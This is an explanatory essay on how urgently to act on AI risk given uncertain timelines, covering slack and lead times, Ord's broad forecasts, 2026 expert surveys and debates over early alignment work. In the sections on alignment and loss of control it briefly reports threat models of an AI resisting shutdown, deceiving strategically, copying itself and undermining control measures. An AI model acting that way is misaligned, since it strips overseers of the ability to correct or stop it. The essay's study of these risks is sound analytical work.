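# Perceived urgency and AI timelines: how soon to act on a risk of uncertain date

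## What urgency means and what it should depend on

Urgency is the loss from delaying action for a given time. It matters in debates over artificial intelligence (AI) because many researchers expect AI systems that match or surpass people at most intellectual work, some of them think such systems could cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows when they will arrive. Forecasts range from a year or two to many decades. How soon governments, companies and researchers should prepare depends on when the systems arrive, how long the preparations take and how much they would achieve.

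### Importance, probability, date and urgency

The importance of a risk is how much harm it would do. Its probability is the chance that the harm happens, and its date is when the harm would happen. In everyday talk, people confuse these with urgency, although each can change while the others stay the same.

Astronomers knew, for example, that the asteroid 2024 YR4, a rock about 60 metres across, would pass close to the Moon on 22 December 2032. In January 2026, *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) put the chance of an impact at about 4.3% and its energy at some 6.5 million tonnes of TNT. The James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid twice in February. According to *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026), the new data reduced the uncertainty more than thirtyfold and put the closest approach at about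 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre. The asteroid's size and the date of the encounter had not changed, but there was no longer a reason to prepare because the probability of impact had fallen to nothing.

A risk can also be enormous and nearly certain without being urgent. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, but waiting a century to deal with that would do no harm.

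Effective altruists, who try to find where money and effort do the most good, commonly rank causes by importance, tractability (how far extra work helps) and neglectedness (how little others are doing). In a forum thread, *urgency in the itn framework*, one participant objected that this scheme leaves out urgency, and others replied by placing it under different existing headings. Each reply had some basis, because the loss from delay depends on how much harm is at stake, whether the problem gets harder to solve with time, and whether anyone else will take it up later.

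### Lead time and slack

The lead time of a protective measure is the time from starting it until it takes effect, which can be well after the work is finished. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay on planning for advanced AI, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates, for example, that a book takes about five years to have a real effect. The author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for publication, and then a year or more passes before enough people have read it.

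Slack is the time until the danger minus the lead time of the measure against it. If the danger is *T* years away and the measure takes *L* years, then

slack = *T* − *L*

When both numbers are known exactly, delaying a measure loses nothing unless the delay exceeds the slack, in which case the measure's whole benefit is lost. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of happening and would kill a million people, and a measure in place beforehand would prevent half of those deaths. Starting the measure before the slack runs out would save 0.1 × 1,000,000 × 0.5 = 50,000 lives in expectation, and starting it later would save none.

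Three invented cases show how little the date settles by itself.

| Danger arrives in | Measure takes | Slack | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 25 years | 5 years | 5 years from now |
| 5 years | 1 year | 4 years | 4 years from now |
| 5 years | 10 years | −5 years | 5 years ago |

A danger 30 years off with a 25-year remedy and a danger 5 years off with a one-year remedy require action at nearly the same time. Someone who went by the dates alone would probably leave the first one alone for a couple of decades. By then it would be 10 years off, with 25 years of work still to do.

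Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used the same reasoning in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) against colleagues who thought advanced AI too distant to worry about. He asked readers to imagine a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. He wrote that people would not wait until 2068 to begin but would start an emergency project at once, because nobody can tell in advance how much time the work needs. The argument depends mostly on that uncertainty, since work known to take three years could start in 2060 and still finish in time. When the time needed is unknown, part of the early work is finding out how long the rest will take.

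The table's last row is a harder case. If a danger is 5 years off and its remedy takes 10, the remedy will come too late even if work starts this year, so hurrying to start it gains nothing. Effort should move to measures that take less than 5 years, even if they protect less well. Planners of asteroid defence face a similar trade-off. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) matched four defences to the warning each requires. A "gravity tractor", a spacecraft that flies beside an asteroid and slowly pulls it off course, usually needs decades. Ramming the asteroid or setting off a nuclear explosion near it needs years to decades. When the warning is very short, only evacuation and shelter remain. As the date of impact approaches, the slower defences stop being feasible and the case for an evacuation plan grows stronger.

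Urgency therefore belongs to a particular measure against a risk, and the same risk can make some work more urgent and other work pointless. Some measures may help even if they are unfinished when the risk arrives. A half-built sea wall may slow a flood, though a half-built spacecraft can't deflect an asteroid. A slow measure also keeps some value when the date is uncertain, because it may be finished in time. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within 5 years, so by his estimate a book begun now keeps about 80% of the value it would have without that deadline.

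### AI timelines, alignment and loss of control

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI of a stated capability will arrive. Forecasters use different capabilities, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, and transformative AI, which is AI able to change the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In his essay for Forethought, Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, meaning he thinks it equally likely to arrive before or after then, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he kept the 2038 median and treated the arrival of such AI as the deadline for alignment, so the date of arrival is the *T* from which to subtract the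 lead time of alignment work.

Alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Developers train modern systems on examples and feedback rather than writing those aims in line by line, and a system can learn different aims from the ones they intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

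That mistake is harmless in a game. Russell worries about a far more capable system with a wrong objective. Such a system could foresee that people would switch it off and take steps to prevent them, since it cannot achieve its objective while it is off. People usually correct faulty technology after seeing the error, but they could no longer do so in this case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible. Others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

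Regulators have not waited for agreement before addressing loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it among four systemic risks that developers must assess. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, includes a model evading the control of its developer or user as one possible source of "catastrophic risk". The California Assembly's analysis of the bill gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This is far below extinction, so "catastrophic" covers harms of very different importance.

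The experimental evidence is harder to interpret. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and a system's ability to copy itself to new machines. They judged the risk "weakly plausible". The label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, and they warn against reading it as a probability. They covered only systems available up to mid-2025, which more capable ones have since replaced. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites newer research on systems that undermine control measures in certain scenarios, but neither paper's evidence shows when loss of control might occur.

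It also doesn't provide a lead time, and there may be several. Uuk and colleagues distinguish alignment from control, pointing out that a fully aligned system stays controllable but that sufficient safeguards might also contain one that is not aligned. If such safeguards take less time to build than reliable alignment, they correspond to the evacuation plan, and an early arrival date would be a reason to favour them.

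High stakes and a near date are not enough to make a risk urgent. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (Chappell, 2026) argues from very few assumptions that if there is even a 1% chance that people will build AI within a decade that humanity might not survive, the risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions. A commenter on the essay, fergusq, disputed the 1% and added that the conclusion would fail even if the figure were right, because nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that does not exist yet. The second objection is more serious, because Chappell's premises cover importance, probability and date, but delay causes a loss only if work done now achieves something that later work could not. Chappell defended the probability and left the value of present safety research to people who knew more about it. His conclusion is best supported for investigation, since that is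 how people would learn whether early work helps.

Waiting can also have benefits, which have to be weighed against the loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Ord made a similar point about research in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), arguing that some work has to start early because it proceeds in stages, while other work goes better once the threat is closer and easier to see.

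### Two ways to get urgency wrong

People can misjudge urgency by applying a cut-off, where their concern drops to almost nothing once a danger lies beyond some horizon. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked fellow researchers when they expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. About two-thirds chose "more than 25 years", which Etzioni described as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and he concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), replied that by this logic people should also ignore climate change. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", yet he thought that work on the danger should begin well in advance. Etzioni's reading of the survey did not account for people who held both views.

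Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) makes a more careful version of the argument. It describes general intelligence as remote, concludes that there is "still plenty of time" to solve alignment, and recommends that researchers give most of their effort to more immediate harms. This is partly sound, because resources are limited and other work should come first if delaying it would do more harm. But there is plenty of time only if alignment can be solved before general intelligence arrives, and the commentary doesn't estimate how long alignment will take. It called general intelligence remote because there was no sign that AI agents could do AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories, so that reason stopped holding within about a year and a half.

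The opposite error is a flat response, in which concern hardly changes when the forecast does. Ord reports that over a five-year period, the average forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5. For a measure with a lead time of 25 years, the slack therefore fell from 25 years to minus 20. A funder who supported that measure equally throughout was either paying for it long before it was needed or is now paying for something that will not be ready in time. But a steady level of concern is not always a mistake. If a remedy takes 5 years and the forecast moves from 30 years to 20, the slack falls from 25 years to 15 and there is still no need to start. Concern may also reflect how bad the outcome would be, which does not change with the forecast date. Survey experiments can test whether people's concern does stay flat.

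The same person can make both errors, paying too much attention to dates and too little. Someone might rate their concern at 7 out of 10 for any danger within 20 years and 1 out of 10 for anything later. They would rate a danger 5 years away six points higher than one 30 years away, as if the date decided everything. But their rating would stay the same if a forecast moved from 15 years to 5, or from 50 to 30, because only a revision that crosses the 20-year line changes it.

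When dates are known exactly, warranted urgency also rises suddenly, but the timing depends on how long the remedy takes. It rises 25 years before the danger for a 25-year remedy, and one year before for a one-year remedy. A person with a fixed 20-year horizon would start the long remedy five years too late and start worrying about the short one 19 years before waiting could do any harm.

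## Turning a forecast into a starting date

When the date of a danger is known, the latest time to start a measure against it is that date minus the measure's lead time. For dangers from AI the date is uncertain, and forecasts spread the probability over many years. A planner can still work out a starting date from such a forecast, but any starting date has some chance of being too late.

### The chance of starting too late

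The calculation needs a forecast and a list of measures with their lead times. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that AI arrives within *t* years. A measure that takes *L* years and starts *s* years from now will be ready after *s* + *L* years, so

chance of being too late = *F*(*s* + *L*)

Ord's forecast for transformative AI, published by Forethought in March 2026, gives a 10% chance that it arrives within 3 years, about 20% within 5, and 50% by 2038, 12 years after publication. If a measure takes five years to prepare and work starts at once, there is about a 20% chance that the measure will be too late. Starting seven years later raises that chance to about 50%, because the measure won't be ready until 2038.

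The gap of 30 percentage points is the probability that AI arrives after the prompt version would have been ready but before the delayed one is. If the measure would save 50,000 lives when ready in time, waiting seven years means 15,000 fewer lives saved in expectation, or a little over 2,000 for each year of delay. That yearly loss is the measure's urgency, and a planner can compare it with the benefit of waiting a year.

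Planners can also choose the chance they are willing to accept and work back to a date. The table does this with Ord's figures, counting from March 2026.

| Lead time | Chance of being too late if started now | Latest start for a 20% chance | Latest start for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10% | in 2 years | in 9 years |
| 5 years | 20% | now | in 7 years |
| 12 years | 50% | 7 years ago | now |

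A measure can be worth starting even if there is a high chance that it will come too late. In Robert Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord accepts that the risk of AI coming first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth, or even by half. If the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quicker alternative, its expected value is still at least five times as high.

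Lead times are often uncertain too. Suppose a line of research is equally likely to take 3 years or 12. On Ord's forecast, it would finish too late in 10% of cases if it takes 3 years and 50% if it takes 12, so its overall chance of finishing too late is 30%.

The formula also leaves out any good that a measure does before it is finished. In *Enough about AI timelines*, the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US complains that people abandon projects that might peak in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster and worse. They forget that a project can do good before its peak, and that AI may arrive after the median date. On Ord's forecast, a project that delivers half its benefit after 3 years and half after 5 keeps 85% of its value, compared with 80% for one that delivers everything after 5 years.

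An earlier forecast can make a measure less urgent. If a measure takes five years to complete and someone gives AI a 90% chance of arriving within that time, starting now gives the measure only a 10% chance of being ready before AI arrives. Delay can therefore reduce that chance by at most 10 percentage points. On Ord's later forecast, waiting seven years reduces the chance of being ready in time by 30 points.

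### Ord's case for broad timelines

In his essay, Ord argues against sorting people into camps with short and long timelines. He thinks nearly everyone should have broad timelines, meaning a forecast that gives real probability both to the next few years and to dates decades away. Well-informed people from different fields disagree by decades, most of them are unsure of their own answers, and nobody is well placed to know who is right. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found much the same across a large set of questions about AI. About half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and about half from uncertainty within each expert's own forecast.

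Even one person's forecast can cover a wide range of dates. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, was a leading advocate of short timelines. His median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would come within about a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord points out that a minister who heard only the median, "4 years", would take it to mean three to five. Kokotajlo's forecast put 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have ignored almost two-thirds of the probability.

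Some of the public disagreement over timelines may come from the same habit. People worried about AI often say that it could transform the world within a few years, and more conservative commentators reply that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Both statements are true under Ord's forecast.

Ord warns policymakers against two mistakes. The first is to treat uncertainty as permission to pick whichever credible date is most convenient. If experts give a volcano a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor of the town below can't carry on as usual just because most of them expect it to stay quiet. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord extends the example to show what the mayor should do. An eruption within a year would leave no time to build earthworks to divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But the eruption might be ten years away, so the town should also start on the earthworks.

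The second mistake is to wait until the uncertainty is resolved. Ord thinks this probably won't happen until the events are under way, when only crude, hurried responses will be possible. Waiting for certainty therefore means starting late (a large *s*) without having decided to. A short wait for a particular piece of evidence can still make sense if that evidence is likely to come and would change the plan. In autumn 2026, several forecasters changed their estimates by years in response to new evidence but remained far apart, which fits Ord's view so far.

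A measure can also be ready in time but useless. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects governments, companies and technology to be much the same as today. By 2035, the leading companies may be different, unemployment may have changed what voters will accept, and AI systems may work differently. Large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. He therefore advises people who plan for later dates to rely less on details of the present, such as who runs a company or a country.

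Even so, he believes that people who work on AI risk undervalue slow projects. After publishing *The Precipice*, he decided there was no time to write another book, and he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for AI timelines. This estimate depends on how much better people's best options are than their second-best ones, and he has no data on that.

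### What experts forecast in late 2026

The forecasts a planner might use instead of Ord's vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The panel included AI scientists, economists, people from industry and "superforecasters", who have strong records at predicting world events. The experts' median year for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

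Those medians apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If it does, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% several years after 2050. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate questions. The panelists were also forecasting when most of them would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it first exists.

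Much shorter forecasts appeared in November 2026. After three months inside the AI company Anthropic, the evaluation organisation METR concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI's contribution. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote that he now expected superintelligence by 2030, though he had recently thought it was most of a decade away. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, gave a still shorter forecast in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project expected that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, one of those colleagues, then debated Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher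 with longer timelines, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

| Forecaster | What arrives | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost | about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |
| Ord, July 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the pace of science and technology | 50% by 2038 |
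| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | 10–20% within three years |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | The same | over 50% within three years |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | by 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI much better than people at almost everything, which people could hardly compete with or control | about one in three within a year, if developers do not slow down |

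Part of the gap arises because the panel answered six months before METR's report and before most of the year's advances in mathematics. But Erdil had seen the same evidence as Kokotajlo, and he traces their disagreement to the single question of how much progress will speed up once AI can do AI research. Better systems may then find ways to make still better ones with the same computer chips. Kokotajlo thinks this loop will probably accelerate progress greatly. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give much credence to the loop running long enough to fit, say, ten years of progress into six months.

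Patel expects the acceleration on the grounds that AI already solves well-defined mathematical problems very quickly and that AI research consists largely of such problems. A company cares whether a new training method works and has little need for a theory of why. Ord told Wiblin that coding and small experiments may not be what holds AI research back. Researchers also have to choose which experiments to run and sometimes invent new designs, and he had not seen AI systems do that. He added that progress on tests does not indicate how many more abilities AI still has to master.

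The starting date depends heavily on whose forecast is used. If a measure takes five years and the planner accepts a 20% chance of being late, work can start as late as 2034 on the panel's figures but must start in 2026 on Ord's. On Christiano's forecast, even a measure that takes one year would be too late in about a third of cases. His figure assumes that developers do not slow down, so a planner who thinks a slowdown is likely should use a lower one. The exception is a planner who is trying to bring about a slowdown, who should keep his figure because it describes what would happen without one.

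The starting date depends on which event is forecast, as well as when it is expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several things people may mean by a timeline, including the time until AI takes over AI research, until it has some effect on the physical world, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and until an AI takeover is obvious. A calculation of when it is too late to start a measure should use the event after which the measure stops helping. For example, rules for how companies automate their research have to be in force before that automation is complete, while support for people who lose their jobs can come later, when AI has spread through the economy.

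Ord chose his threshold with this in mind. A commenter on the Forethought essay objected that it was too vague to forecast, because people could argue for years over whether AI was able to take over the world, as they already argue over AGI. Ord agreed that the definition was vague but said a precise one would be less useful. If he forecast when AI could do 99% of remote jobs, he would also have to forecast how that date relates to the deadline for alignment, and he might spend his time on the last 1% of jobs, which has little to do with that deadline. This is a fair defence for planning, but the vagueness makes his forecast hard to score afterwards, so other people have less to go on in deciding how far to trust it.

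### How reliable past forecasts have been

Turning a forecast into a starting date is wasted effort if AI forecasts carry no information, and their record gives some grounds for thinking they carry none. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, some of whom had answered a similar survey in 2016. Over those three years, the date by which this group collectively gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. But between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the wider field's date for machines that could outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

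Answers also depend heavily on the question. In the 2023 round, researchers gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but even odds of all occupations becoming fully automatable by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, though the two events are nearly the same. A published forecast such as "50% by 2047" also depends on how analysts process the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps call for judgement.

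More recent forecasts have tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. In August 2025 or later, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

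The forecasts were furthest off on unsolved mathematics. In September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers had given a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. The experts surveyed by Murphy and colleagues were closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027.

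Todd's comparison covers short-range forecasts of measures such as test scores and company revenue, so it can't show how well people predict events as far off as 2040. Not every forecast was too slow, either. He and most others correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment by now. Transformative AI, on Ord's definition, involves a change in the world's rate of progress as well as in what the systems can do. A forecaster who corrects only for the test scores that rose faster than predicted may therefore expect transformative AI too early.

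The record is a good reason to distrust a narrow forecast, whether for 2027 or 2060, but not to ignore the next few years, because someone who knows nothing about when AI will arrive has no grounds for ruling them out. The calculation also doesn't require a complete forecast. If Ord's 20% chance for the next five years should be 10%, a five-year measure that starts now keeps 90% of its value, and if it should be 40%, the measure keeps 60%. To weigh delaying the measure by a year, a planner needs only the chance that AI arrives in the sixth year, and it makes no difference whether AI would otherwise take 40 years or 80.

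### How long preparations take

Researchers have studied lead times much less than arrival dates, though lead times count equally in the sum *s* + *L*. Laws are the clearest examples. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, more than four years later. The original proposal had no rules for such models. Because work on a broad law had started early, lawmakers already had a bill to which they could add these unplanned rules.

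American states can move faster. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. But legislators had introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, which the governor vetoed that September. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, the lead time was almost two years. In the US Congress, most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start, in addition to the time needed to pass the bill.

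Lead times for technical work vary widely. In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, johnswentworth (2022) allowed about 18 months to build, test and deploy the best alignment idea available at any given time, though he thought the true figure was probably under six months. He allowed three to five years of study before a talented newcomer makes important progress. Founding a field takes longer. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to start a field called AI governance, and Ord did not know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments seek their advice.

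| Measure | Lead time | Chance of being too late on Ord's forecast, if started in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying an existing alignment idea | up to 18 months | under 10% |
| Training a new researcher | 3 to 5 years | 10% to 20% |
| A law like the EU AI Act | over 4 years | 10% to 20% |
| Founding a research field | about 10 years | 20% to 50% |

These are single cases and rules of thumb, and some of the delays could be shortened. One of johnswentworth's readers suggested paying engineers to build the best current alignment idea into working models, to shorten the time between having an idea and using it. That would be very valuable if AI were close, but a waste if it were decades away.

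### Whether timelines affect what to do

Some people who take the risk seriously think the focus on dates is misplaced. johnswentworth argued that timelines matter to decisions only when they are very short. If a good idea takes 18 months to deploy and AI is further off than that, researchers should be looking for better ideas, whether they have 10 years or 100. Recruitment and training decisions depend on a horizon of about five years. On this view, a date beyond that may greatly affect humanity's chances of survival, but it hardly changes what anyone should do now.

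This follows if his lead times are right. When every useful measure takes five years or less, there is ample time for each whether the forecast is 30 years or 100. His conclusion therefore depends on no valuable measure taking longer. A reader asked whether he would care about timelines if deploying an alignment idea took five years. He replied that he would care a little about the difference between 10 years and 100, but still hardly at all about the difference between 30 and 100. Ord's ten-year field would extend the range of dates that matter further.

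The argument from johnswentworth also relied on most forecasters in 2022 being very confident that AI would not take off within 18 months. Christiano now gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance within 12 months if nothing slows development. By johnswentworth's test, timelines are now relevant to anyone who finds that forecast credible.

Other readers objected that the date affects which work is useful as well as when to start it. If dangerous AI is less than ten years away, it will probably resemble today's systems, and methods for inspecting those systems should still apply. If it is further away, it might have a different design on which those methods fail. johnswentworth agreed that the design matters but thought researchers should study it directly instead of inferring it from the date. That works when the evidence is about designs, but some evidence is about dates. Another reader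 gave the example of the world losing the ability to make chips, which would delay AI and so make it more likely that somebody invented a different design first.

Some measures can be started too early. One proposal in the exchange was to slow AI down by buying up the supply of chips, or the companies that make them. johnswentworth expected manufacturers to raise production within about two years and new firms to enter the market within about five. If he is right, a purchase made 20 years before the danger would stop working long before it was needed. For measures that wear off, a forecast therefore sets both the earliest and the latest sensible starting date.

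Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued more broadly in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022) that the right actions are mostly the same across the plausible range of timelines. He accepted that timelines look important at first, for instance to someone choosing between using their influence now and building skills for later, but pointed out that people had already spent at least dozens of working years on the subject. *Enough about AI timelines* applies the same reasoning to campaigning. It argues that a pause on developing the most advanced models is worth demanding whether the danger is 2 or 10 years away, and that a plan that has to change with every new forecast was probably too fragile to begin with.

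This argument is correct for a measure that is worth starting at once on every credible forecast, because more forecasting would not change the decision. It is less convincing for people who have yet to decide whether to act. A reply to the PauseAI post pointed out that most of those who could take the most important actions do not expect very powerful AI within the decade, and that careful forecasts had already helped to get governments' attention. A planner with limited money also has to choose between measures that are all worth doing, and the lead times and dates affect which comes first.

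The most sweeping version of the claim is that the only timeline question that matters is whether superintelligence will arrive within the lifetime of people now alive. If it will, and nobody knows how to make it safe, work should begin today whether it is 5 years away or 40. This is a good reason to care about the problem, and it may persuade people who distrust precise dates, but it gives little help in choosing what to work on. For example, one plan would be to raise human intelligence by editing genes and leave alignment to the people who resulted. This is an option with 40 years available but useless with 5, because those people would first have to grow up.

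## Judging which alignment work is worth doing early

A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive and an estimate of how long the work takes give the latest date to start, but not how useful the work will be if done that early. The loss from delay depends on the kind of work. Researchers studying a distant danger may choose the wrong problem, while recruiting and training people benefits from an early start.

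### Ord's five considerations

In his 2014 article, Ord compared doing an hour of work to reduce existential risks (risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) early with doing it later. He found one general reason to wait and four to start early.

The reason to wait is what he called nearsightedness. People see distant threats poorly, so they often misjudge what will help. Suppose someone spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe. She may then learn that another risk mattered more, that she had studied the wrong part of the AI problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have achieved more. If she had waited, she could have made a better choice about what to work on.

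Course setting means checking whether current plans point in the wrong direction and changing them if they do. An early correction is worth more because more of the later work benefits from it. Ord's example was a community that trains specialists for one risk when it should train people who could work on several.

Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation. A student who earns a degree at 20 can use it for longer than one who earns it at 50. Ord also included anything that makes an organisation less likely to collapse.

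Growth is work that produces more work later. Money invested at a few per cent a year above inflation buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting supporters can produce more, because some of them recruit others. Ord thought that an extra hour of recruiting early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He expected this growth to slow once the people easiest to persuade had joined. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or fall apart.

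Serial depth means that work has to be done in stages. No number of builders can put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth. If alignment requires a long chain of discoveries, hiring ten times as many researchers in the final year will not make up for ten lost years. Ord was least sure about this consideration. Examples from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years might be enough, and he could not say how that compared with the danger of working on the wrong problem.

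He did give rough sizes for the other effects, though these were judgements with no data or formal model behind them. He found it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or a better direction was worth ten times as much. If both figures are relative to later research, an hour of recruitment in 2014 would have been worth more than a hundred hours of specific research that year.

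He advised building capacity first. Money, influence and supporters can serve whatever purpose turns out to matter, so they lose little value if people misjudge early on what will be needed. He thought most of the specialist research could wait for later decades. He made exceptions for early research that tests whether a risk is real, earns academic respect or gives supporters something concrete to rally around, and justified them all by their effects on direction and growth.

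The advice depended on the timelines expected at the time. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and among leading researchers it was 2050. That left 25 to 35 years for a movement to grow. If the labour available to it grows by 20% a year, an hour added in 2014 becomes about 115 hours by 2040, but an hour added in 2026 becomes only about nine by 2038, Ord's present median date for transformative AI. Shorter timelines reduce the advantage of growth, and they also weaken the case for postponing research, because the threat is closer and easier to see. Ord recommended favouring capacity for "the next decade", which ended in 2024, so by his own schedule direct research should already be taking over.

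### The argument that it is too early

Some AI researchers thought direct work on the danger was a waste of time on any schedule. The best-known version comes from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but he knew of no productive way to work on it yet. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he was still making the comparison at a conference in 2016. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng added that the fear was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom", when job losses were a real problem that AI developers would cause.

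Ng made one claim about when human-level AI would arrive and another about what early work could achieve. The claim about timing is less plausible now, since even the cautious expert panel of 2026 put about a 20% chance on AGI by 2039. The claim about early work could be true even if AI were close. Ng pointed out that translation systems had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated far worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. If he was right, safety researchers in 2015 were trying to protect people from a machine without knowing how it would work.

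In *No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work*, a 2015 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander describes readers comparing early AI safety work to Alan Turing trying to prevent computer hacking in 1945. Turing might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies couldn't read them, which would have been sensible at the time but useless against hackers on the internet. An unsigned list of questions and answers, *Why should we prepare for human-level AI technology now*, attributes a similar comparison to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, between AI safety work and studying the safety of turbojets in 1920.

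The commenter fergusq raised the same objection to Chappell's argument, and it applies however dangerous or close AI may be. Even Alexander was unsure that early research would help. He was more than 95% confident that people would eventually build AI far more capable than themselves and that their survival would then depend on its goals. He was only about 50% confident that useful research was already possible and that leaving it until later would be unwise.

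Russell, who used an asteroid comparison to show why a distant problem can need immediate work, also replied directly to Ng. He wrote that nobody is seriously trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments are putting huge resources into more capable AI. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. This is a good answer to the claim that the danger is remote, but it gives less reason to think early research would work. Engineers already know that people need oxygen and how to calculate an asteroid's path, while AI researchers in 2015 had no equivalent knowledge of the systems they were worried about.

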